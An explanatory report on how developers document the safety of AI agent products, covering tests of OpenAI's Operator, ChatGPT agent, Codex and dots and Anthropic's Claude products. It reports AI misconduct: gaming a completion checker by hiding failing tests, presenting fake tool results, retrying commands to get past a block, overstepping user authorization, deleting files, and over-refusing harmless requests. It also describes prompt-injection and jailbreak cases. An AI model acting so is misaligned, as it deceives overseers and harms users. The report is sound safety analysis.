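# Safety documentation for AI agents, products and features built on existing models

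## Models, products and the documents that describe them

Safety documentation means the reports that AI developers publish about the risks of what they release, including which tests they ran, what they found, and which protections they added. Most of these reports are about a model, the trained part of an AI system. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People usually use a model through a product, such as a chat window, a coding tool, or a browser that clicks and types for them. One model can run many products, and companies often launch a new product on a model they released earlier. Developers and their critics disagree about whether the model's existing report is enough in that case or the product needs its own.

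### The layers of an agent product

A chat model that can only answer might respond to a request for running shoes under $100 with a few paragraphs, leaving the user to buy a pair. If the developer then connects the model to a web browser, lets the user sign it in to an email account and a shop, and allows it to pay, more things can go wrong, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

OpenAI introduced always-on agents called "dots" on September 29, 2026. An agent is a product in which a model takes actions, such as browsing or sending email, with limited human input. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a model that already existed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes what was new around the model: a separate computer for each dot, connections to the apps a user chooses,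 rules that the user can write, and a check before the dot acts.

Such a product runs on an underlying model. In a chat window, the model's failures take the form of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes many risks of this kind, including convincing falsehoods, hate speech and advice on planning attacks. These can do real damage, but a person usually has to read the text and act on it first.

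The software around the model is called scaffolding, or a harness. It gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and runs it repeatedly until a task is done. Errors can build up over these runs, because if the model misreads a page at one step, it may rely on that mistake in the next. Scaffolding can also make a model more capable, for instance by running it several times on the same problem and keeping the best answer. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill on its own may therefore pass it with better scaffolding.

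Tools such as a browser or a terminal for running code expose a model to material written by strangers. An ordinary browser treats a hostile page as untrusted. One expert told Fortune (2025) that in an AI browser the page can shape what the software does next, which means web content can hijack the agent. Browsing also creates a privacy problem, because a model that searches well can collect online information about a private person. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, for a product that searches the web and writes reports, lists protecting personal information published online among the main areas of new safety work.

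How much harm a hijacking or a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning which accounts it can access and what it may do there. Only an agent with email access can pass private emails to an attacker or mistakenly send a message to the wrong person. Nobody can take that message back, and a purchase or a deleted file may be just as hard to undo.

Safeguards are meant to limit these risks. Some are in the model, which its developer can train to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the product, such as a prompt that asks the user to confirm a payment, a list of blocked websites, or a second model that watches for attacks. Product safeguards can fail because users approve prompts without reading them, and attackers can try to fool the second model as well as the first. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an early browsing agent, concedes that many of the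 agent's protections rely on machine learning models, whose resistance to attack is still an open research problem. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called residual risk.

The last layer is the user, who may be careless or may mean harm. A fraudster can get a chat model to write a deceptive letter, but an agent could also find the addresses and send it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, writing that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

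### Model cards, system cards and addenda

The model card, the oldest of the documents now in use, describes a model, its tests and its limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The card would take one or two pages and give the model's version and type, its intended uses and the uses outside its scope, the data behind the tests, and results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. The paper includes example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues expected the readers to include software developers who build products on a model's predictions.

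The developer of a smile detector can easily write a short list of its intended uses. This isn't possible for a general-purpose language model, because its developer cannot foresee every product that will run on it. The intended-use section, which tied a model to its setting, therefore became the hardest part of the model card to fill in.

In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that model cards do not give a full picture, because products combine several models with other software and human decisions. Its example was an image classifier, which predicts what a picture contains. One product might use the prediction to flag harmful posts and another to recommend posts, with quite different effects on people. Meta's pilot card described how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. It was more an explanation for the public than a report on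 safety tests, and Meta warned that such a card could go out of date as the system changed. Meta still publishes a card for the feed, *Instagram Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026.

OpenAI came to use "system card" for a developer's safety report on a release. Its 2023 card for GPT-4 is named after a model, but OpenAI explained in a footnote that the document often looks at the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* likewise covers both the image-generation model and the protections around it, including ChatGPT's refusals to write prompts for certain images.

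The term "system card" has never reliably indicated whether a document evaluates a model or a whole system, so readers have to check the test set-ups to find out what was measured. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, reports evaluations "run on the base model, without system-level safeguards". Testing this way is useful because it shows whether the model behaves acceptably when nothing else catches its errors, but the results are model-level, meaning they concern only the model itself. A system-level result would concern the model with its tools, permissions and safeguards, as users meet it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is about a product that includes a browser, a terminal and connections to outside apps such as Google Drive.

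An addendum is a shorter document that adds to an earlier card and relies on it for the rest. When OpenAI moved Operator from its GPT-4o model to the newer o3, it published new figures for the product's main risks and referred readers to the earlier Operator card for details of the protections. That card relied on the GPT-4o card for some of its risk ratings. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants the full account has to read the earlier cards and trust that their findings still hold. Addenda can also introduce a new model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

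### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that most clearly separates agents from chat models. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, to make the agent act against its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the content as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from information. George Chalhoub, who studies human-computer interaction at University College London, told Fortune that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

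OpenAI gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. In another example, from eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an agent that should have drafted an out-of-office reply followed a hidden message and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. These attacks succeed only if the agent reads the message, the model follows it, the permissions allow the email to be sent, and no safeguard blocks it. A test of the model alone can measure how often it follows such messages, which is only one of these four conditions.

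Filtering out suspicious phrases will not end prompt injection. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people rather than crude commands, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). eWeek reported that the company expects prompt injection, like scams, will probably never be fully solved.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

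Much of the testing in today's cards addresses a different set of risks, those from dangerous capabilities. Several leading developers publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The version in force in early 2025 rated models from low to critical in four areas and allowed deployment only of models rated medium or below after safeguards were applied. The second version, which OpenAI first applied to its o3 and o4-mini models, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

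In a framework, a capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", in wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but none as High in self-improvement. OpenAI's framework does not track resistance to prompt injection, so an agent could stay below every threshold and still be manipulated into handing over its user's mail.

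### The dispute over whether a product needs its own card

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for June 2025 make the simplest case for relying on the model's card. The company had launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and referred readers to the o3 card for full safety details because the underlying model was the same. It reasoned similarly about GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI considered its results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not repeat most of the tests.

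There is a serious argument for this approach. A developer may test a model with the best tools and prompts it can find, which is called elicitation, and judge it safe to release even if outsiders build hostile scaffolding around it. That testing should then cover the developer's own, more cautious products. A commenter on Mahajan and a co-author's *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post about GPT-5.4 Pro, attributed roughly this view to OpenAI. The approach also saves the staff and time needed to repeat a full set of tests for every feature, and an improvement to a model can benefit every product that uses it.

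Mahajan and the co-author had complained that OpenAI's card for the March 2026 release covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the more capable Pro version. After readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model with extra scaffolding, the two corrected their post but still recommended that outsiders test such systems. They also thought it very unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk. The discussion includes an earlier reply by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, to the company's o3-pro decision. Brundage wrote that the point of the term "system card" is that "the model isn't the only thing ...", and that a company that skips a full assessment should say so and explain why.

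Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the objection further in 2024. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never sees. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Engineers in other fields routinely start from the setting in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on general-purpose models with the assessment of a self-driving car, which covers the road layout, speed limits and weather.

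Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. That seems right, because the two families of risk differ. For dangerous capabilities, a test of the model can set an upper limit for the products built on it, though the limit is only as reliable as the elicitation. OpenAI made an exception for GPT-5's pro setting and reran the biological tests, because the model was already near the High threshold and the extra computing power could raise its scores. Hijacking, leaks and serious mistakes have no obvious upper limit, because the damage depends on what the agent reads and what it is allowed to do. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 mostly withstood injections typed directly into a chat, while attacks through tools and outside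 content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Those results appeared in a model family's card, however, so a developer can test agent-like settings there too. How well such a test applies to a product depends on how closely the test resembles the product.

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the tools, scaffolding or safeguards are the most direct evidence in the dispute, because they show whether results change too much for one card to serve many products. Developers' cards show what companies thought worth testing again, and surveys show how common such retesting is. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 products. Launches and incidents can expose failures that nobody tested for, although the public learns only of those that somebody reports.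 Companies' warnings to users are evidence of the risks they believe remain. Separately, safety frameworks and laws determine what a developer must assess and publish when the product changes but the model does not.

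## What OpenAI has published about its agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and has since released several more products that act for their users. Its safety documents for these products show which tests it ran on each one and which results it took from an underlying model's system card.

### Operator

Operator viewed web pages through screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard to interact with them. OpenAI built Operator's model by training GPT-4o further, so the company could draw on GPT-4o's system card for some risks. For the new risks, it considered who might be at fault: a user who requests something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that tries to hijack the agent.

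Operator refused 97% of requests for illegal activities or purchases, on a test set whose size OpenAI did not give. It refused every request in a test about searching for sensitive personal data. This caution made the product less useful. Operator answered 55% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

To measure mistakes, OpenAI turned the safeguards off and gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from large batches of emails, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medicine, and ordered the wrong food.

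The main protection against such errors was that Operator asked the user to confirm before it sent an email or completed a purchase. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. The estimate seems to be based on how often Operator asked, because the card doesn't give an error count for the 100 tasks with confirmations switched on. If so, it depends on users reading each confirmation and noticing what is wrong. Operator also refused some tasks, such as bank transfers, and paused on email sites whenever the user stopped watching.

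To test for prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which an attack had succeeded against some earlier version of the model. With no protection, the attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios. Instructions in the model's prompt reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and judged only one truly concerning. A second model, which monitored the screen for attacks, detected that one. In a separate test, the second model detected 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens.

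None of these figures estimates how often a real attack would succeed, because OpenAI picked scenarios that had worked before and real attackers will invent others. For example, after red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) came up with new attacks, the second model's detection rate was only 79%. OpenAI raised it to 99% in a day.

In assessing Operator's dangerous capabilities, OpenAI kept GPT-4o's ratings of medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity. It reasoned that Operator's only new ability was using a computer by sight, which could plausibly affect two tests, one on biology and one on whether a model can acquire money and computing power by itself. OpenAI adapted both tests for Operator, which completed 1% of the biology tasks. In one task, Operator found the right page with a virus's genome in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters correctly.

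Operator was low-risk in these tests largely because it was bad at reading its own screen. One task included creating a Bitcoin wallet, which Operator did in 10% of attempts and GPT-4o, without the visual interface, did in 86%. A product can therefore score well below the model it is built on, and a low rating caused by a poor interface is weak evidence about the next product, which may have a better one.

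In March 2025 OpenAI offered Operator's model to outside developers and added a section to the card. Developers could run the model outside a browser and rewrite its standing instructions, which made a successful hijacking potentially more damaging and safeguards easier to get around. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, and OpenAI recommended human oversight. Red-teamers looked for risks specific to this use. OpenAI reported their findings without figures, concluding that the existing safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse remained possible. It gave no new rates for hijacking or missed confirmations.

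### Deep research and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, before publishing its system card. Web access made testing harder, because a model that can browse during a test may find the answers online and score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Testers call this contamination. The deep research card discusses it at length, and OpenAI referred readers to that discussion when it published the ChatGPT agent card on July 17, 2025.

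Browsing can also make a model's card out of date, because a product that browses may do better than the card reports. OpenAI first tested how often o3 makes things up with browsing off. To compare o3 fairly with ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, OpenAI tested it again with browsing on, and o3 did better than its card had reported.

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's searching with Operator's visual browser and other tools. OpenAI described it as a new model in the same family as o3, so it was more than an existing model in new software, and OpenAI published a full system card for it. Many of the tests compared it with both versions of Operator.

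| Behavior tested | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protects data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protects data it would have to go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

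The newer product was better than its immediate predecessor at ignoring stray instructions but worse at everything else in the table, including keeping data from an attacker. OpenAI pointed out that the injection results cover only the model's behavior. The finished product had more protection, including monitors that look for attacks and a terminal that could download only images and certain datasets. OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that an attacker could not extract it. The card does not report how often attacks succeed against all these protections combined.

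Some of the product tests were very small. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might carelessly reveal private data, and the agent passed all eight. An agent that failed one in five such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in six.

### Why ChatGPT agent received a High rating in biology

The largest group of tests for ChatGPT agent concerned biological weapons. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had been close to that threshold, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single one seeming decisive, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

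The test results were mixed, so this was a judgment call. OpenAI ran many of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse, because refusals would hide the model's knowledge.

- On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model but remained below the median expert's 42%.
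- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat a score of 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD-level experts. It did not beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found a clearer difference on work that depends on searching the literature. It chose ten very hard questions of this type that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found the agent more accurate than o3 at identifying the courses of action that would do the most harm for the least effort. On questions where searching helped little, the agent did about as well as o3. When a biological design tool failed to install, the agent wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

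SecureBio's work also shows that a product can change while it is being tested. Partway through, the agent apparently began answering after one short step of about 15 seconds instead of running long chains of searches and code. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, and anyone reading only those scores would have concluded that the agent was less capable than the older model.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's errors could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work.

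The agent gained little in the framework's other two areas. It performed about as well as o3 on hacking challenges and no better than earlier models on AI research tasks. The biology tests were worth rerunning because the product's new strength, gathering scattered information, is useful in biology. OpenAI warned that all its capability results are lower bounds.

#### The novice study

OpenAI also tested novices directly, because experts' opinions about novices are indirect evidence. A vendor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering other than biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes on producing either abrin, a poison, or anthrax. They could use only search engines and similar resources for one quiz, and could also use ChatGPT agent for the other. The average abrin score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. The average anthrax score was 37.8% without the agent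 and 36.9% with it. Between 33 and 48 people took each version.

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. The study could support little more than that, because its designers chose the number of participants to detect a considerable difference, 0.6 standard deviations. The margins of error OpenAI published mean that the true effect on the abrin score could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The participants also used the product with its safeguards, so their scores reflect both the agent's knowledge and its refusals. The study's hour is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI assumes a real attacker would need.

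#### The biological safeguards

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could also help someone make weapons. On hard prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, its answers were safe 87.9% of the time. As further protection, a fast filter checked all traffic for biology-related material and sent what it flagged to a slower reasoning model. The filter caught 96% of biology-related material, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content on a deliberately difficult test set. About a third of what the reasoning model flagged in that test was harmless.

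OpenAI defends a miss rate of 16%, which looks high for a protection against biological weapons, by arguing that an attacker would have to succeed repeatedly over a long period. Human reviewers and automated scans would probably lead to a ban before then. The most serious threat is therefore a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on any request, because the attacker could reuse it at every step.

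The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used inside information such as the monitors' reasoning to identify seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for further tests. FAR.AI, a research organization, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI accepted that someone might find another universal jailbreak after launch, and relied on rewards for people who report them and a team to fix them quickly.

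### Codex

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025 and later gave it internet access. A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. If the sandbox has no network connection, an instruction hidden in a code file may still lead the agent to damage the project, but the agent cannot send the user's secrets to a stranger. Even if the model stays the same, opening the connection removes that barrier and lets the agent read pages that strangers wrote.

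OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later protection in Codex called Auto-review. When the agent wants to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a separate model decides whether they are safe. It blocks any it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested whether agents would try to get around a block to finish their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7.3% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

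OpenAI also took more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled them. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to real use than invented ones, though OpenAI's employees may use Codex differently from its customers. Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. In a shared set of about 50,000 of the tasks, its written reasoning showed this suspicion 8.83% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

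These Codex results appear in a model's card because OpenAI ran the tests to judge a new model in an existing product. To measure the effect of a change to Codex itself, such as opening its network access, OpenAI would have to run the tests with the same model before and after the change.

### Dots

OpenAI built dots on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on September 3, 2026. Dots launched on September 29, first for subscribers to the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working when its user is away. An always-on agent reads more messages from strangers than one that runs for ten minutes, and its user is less likely to be watching.

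On launch day, OpenAI published a post for users and an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card. The post explains the product's controls, including secure sign-ins. The appendix reports tests of dots, many of which were run with the product's own harness. It reuses the model's ratings for dangerous capabilities, which are High in biology and chemistry and Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity.

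OpenAI checked whether its cybersecurity safeguards still worked in the new software. They blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both dots and Codex. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. It makes sense to test the safeguards separately from the model's hacking skill, since new software around the model could easily break a filter without adding to that skill.

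#### Hijacking tests

In the main test of prompt injection, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by an AI system that knew the dot's tools and its rules for asking permission. OpenAI ran this test 100 times, and no attack succeeded. In a second test, the attacking system revised one email after each failure, using what it had learned, and failed in all 2,638 attempts. These tests are much larger than Operator's, which used 31 scenarios. Even so, with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3% of runs, and the result covers only the kinds of attack this one system could devise.

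Human red-teamers got further than the automated tests. They failed to hijack dots with attachments or hidden instructions, but early testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. Permissive instructions are plausible for a product meant to work unattended. OpenAI did not publish how many attacks worked, so readers cannot compare the human results with the perfect automated score.

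#### Effects of running for longer

Because Dots are persistent, OpenAI added tests that gave GPT-6 Astra a clock, the ability to wait, and simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year. In one test, a warning prohibited an action, but Astra kept attempting it in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% with a one-year deadline. The situations were mostly low-stakes and the product's safeguards were off. Extra time made almost no difference, which suggests that the ordinary model results would have been an adequate guide to this behavior.

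The number of tasks mattered much more. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one. The limits of what the user had authorized shifted along the way, often without an announcement. Dots overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, for instance by carrying information from one task into another. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. A single-task test would have missed this problem, and real dots may handle far more than a dozen tasks.

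Dots handled explicit changes better. They responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes where something changed partway through a task, including all 17 in which the user's permissions explicitly changed. On a difficult set of workplace tasks, their rate of severe misbehavior was 0.84%, slightly lower than in Codex. Dots had stricter instructions about confirmation in that comparison, so the harness alone may not explain the small difference.

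OpenAI adapted Auto-review for dots and tested it on 30 invented cases in each of six categories, including spending money and sharing private data. Auto-review was weakest when it was unclear what the user had authorized, and dots also tended to overstep in that situation. Because of this overlap, Auto-review and dots' own restraint together provide less protection than their separate scores suggest.

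OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The September results for dots come from GPT-6 Astra, apart from a comparison with GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI moves dots to a newer model, the tests of long task sequences would be the most important to repeat, because general model tests are least likely to replace them.

### What a developer's own documents can establish

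As the developer, OpenAI can run tests that outsiders cannot, such as counting Operator's errors with the safeguards removed or replaying 5,000 requests from its employees' dots to see how many Auto-review would block. Its documents are good evidence that particular failures occur, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing results such as ChatGPT agent's weaker protection of data.

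The documents OpenAI publishes about its agents are limited evidence that a product is safe. OpenAI bases its launch decisions on internal safeguards reports and publishes only summaries, leaving out details that might help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but readers must then trust the company on the points where a product is most vulnerable. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can judge from the dots appendix whether the remaining attacks are hard to carry out.

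Comparing one card with the next is also risky, because the tests change. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set, which allowed a fair comparison. Without such reruns, a lower score may only mean that the test got harder. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models did too well on them.

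A card also describes a product as it was at launch. OpenAI wrote that it might later revisit its decisions to disable ChatGPT agent's memory, restrict its terminal and require users to watch it on sensitive sites. Changing any of these would alter the risk even if the model stayed the same. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests, which examine whether the model stays within its instructions. It said that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

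## What Anthropic has published about its agents

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major model release and puts much of its safety evidence about products in a chapter on "agentic safety". The rest is in launch posts, research posts and help pages. The evidence about a Claude product is spread over documents about several models, whereas OpenAI wrote separate cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent.

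### Computer use

Computer use lets Claude see a screen and operate the programs on it. Anthropic introduced the feature in October 2024 and covered it in an addendum to a model card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, also covers computer use together with a model. Its chapter on agentic safety has sections on malicious uses of computer use, prompt injection against it, and malicious use of coding agents.

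By May 2026 Anthropic had a standard way of running these tests. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, it gave the model a sandboxed computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. It ran each task twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of the time, down from 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed most of the drop to the newer model's readiness to start a task without asking whether its purpose was harmful. For example, the model tended to treat collecting public data as a routine technical job.

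In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the refusal rate for malicious requests rose instead, from 91.2% with Opus 4.7 to 95.1% with Opus 4.8. The tests for the two products use different requests as well as different tools, so the products may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a single refusal score for the model would have hidden the decline in the other product.

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic tested computer use and both products without its additional protections. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. These results do not show how many malicious requests the finished products would let through.

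The evidence on computer use in the Opus 4.8 card is spread across several chapters. The agentic safety chapter covers misuse and hijacking, the alignment chapter covers "overeager" behavior, and the capabilities chapter gives the model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of skill at operating a computer.

### Claude Code

The misuse test for Claude Code is closer to the real product because Anthropic ran it with the product's usual tools and standing instructions. It consists of 61 requests that break the company's usage policy, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic made each request ten times. Without the permitted requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Opus 4.8 completed 92.1% of the permitted requests.

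Anthropic also announced in this part of the card that it had removed a safeguard from Claude Code. Whenever the model read a file, Claude Code used to add a reminder to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic concluded that the reminder no longer gave a measurable benefit with any model in Claude Code. Earlier results that relied on the reminder therefore describe a version of Claude Code that no longer exists, even for customers who still use the same model.

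Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, to test how well its models resist hijacking. Gray Swan's automated attacker could not hijack the latest models in coding tasks, so the two companies trained a stronger attacker. Anthropic then tested each model with and without its safeguards, which separates the model's own resistance from the protection the product adds.

The evidence on destructive actions is less specific to Claude Code because it comes from the alignment chapter, for which Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in a variety of scaffolds, mostly outside Claude Code, Cowork and the Claude app. The company warned that the chapter doesn't cover differences in behavior caused by changes to those apps or to safeguards outside the model. Anthropic found far fewer reckless and destructive actions than in the two previous Opus models, but some people who tried Opus 4.8 before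 release reported that it deleted files when the need to do so was debatable.

While monitoring its staff's use and its test runs, Anthropic found a case in which Opus 4.8 planned to get around a check in its scaffold. A second model checked whether Opus 4.8 had really finished, but it read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. It kept sending Opus 4.8 back because some software tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the checker, decided that the checker was wrong, and planned to produce enough clean output to push the failures out of the checker's view. Anthropic described such behavior as very rare. The plan depended on the scaffold as well as the model, because it would not have worked if the checker had read the whole record.

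Other weaknesses are in the software around the model. In late August 2026, version 2.1.251 of Claude Code included five security fixes, according to *Claude in Chrome opens to everyone* (2026), from the unofficial newsletter This week in Claude. The fixes closed ways to bypass the product's permissions and to reach files through manipulated paths. Tests of a model's judgment can't find flaws in the software that enforces its permissions, so an account of Claude Code's safety has to include its software updates as well as the system cards.

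### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser, using accounts the user has already signed in to. Anthropic tested it for a year and changed both the model and the product several times in that period. The most complete record of the first four months is Anthropic's help page *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

| Date | Change | Where Anthropic described it |
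|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Preview for 1,000 subscribers | Launch post with test results; release notes |
| September 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 becomes the default model; Claude can work across several tabs | Release notes |
| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 becomes the default; Claude can upload images | Release notes |
| November 24, 2025 | Choice of Opus 4.5; scheduled tasks; approval of a whole plan at once | Release notes; research post with test results |
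| December 18, 2025 | Access for all paid plans; connection to Claude Code | Release notes |
| August 2026 | General release; automatic approval of actions | Launch post with test results |

#### The preview

*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's launch post, was in effect the extension's first safety report. It describes 123 test cases based on 29 kinds of attack, and compares the extension with and without its new protections and with the older computer use feature. Anthropic ran all the tests in "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for fewer approvals, so the results did not depend on users being alert. The company said that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. The Opus 4.1 addendum, published the same month, has no section on browsers in its agentic safety chapter.

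In a post also titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Simon Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of the announcement and its help article to security risks. Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", had predicted two days earlier that nobody could build this kind of extension safely.

#### The beta

The release notes list two changes of default model over the next two months, but no test results for either. Anthropic published browser results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in November, in a research post accompanying Opus 4.5 and the wider beta. The company tested each of four models on its own, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved safeguards. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by much more than replacing the oldest model with the newest did, so a report on the model alone would have missed most of the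 improvement in this product.

Anthropic also began including browser tests in its model cards at this point. The table of contents of the Opus 4.5 card lists a section on browser use alongside those on coding and computer use.

The research post does not mention scheduled tasks or plan approval, which were released on the same day. Both let Claude do more without a person checking each step. Tests in autonomous mode are a reasonable substitute for tests of plan approval, since autonomous mode and plan approval both remove most confirmations. They are less informative about scheduled tasks, because the user may not be there to notice something odd and stop the task.

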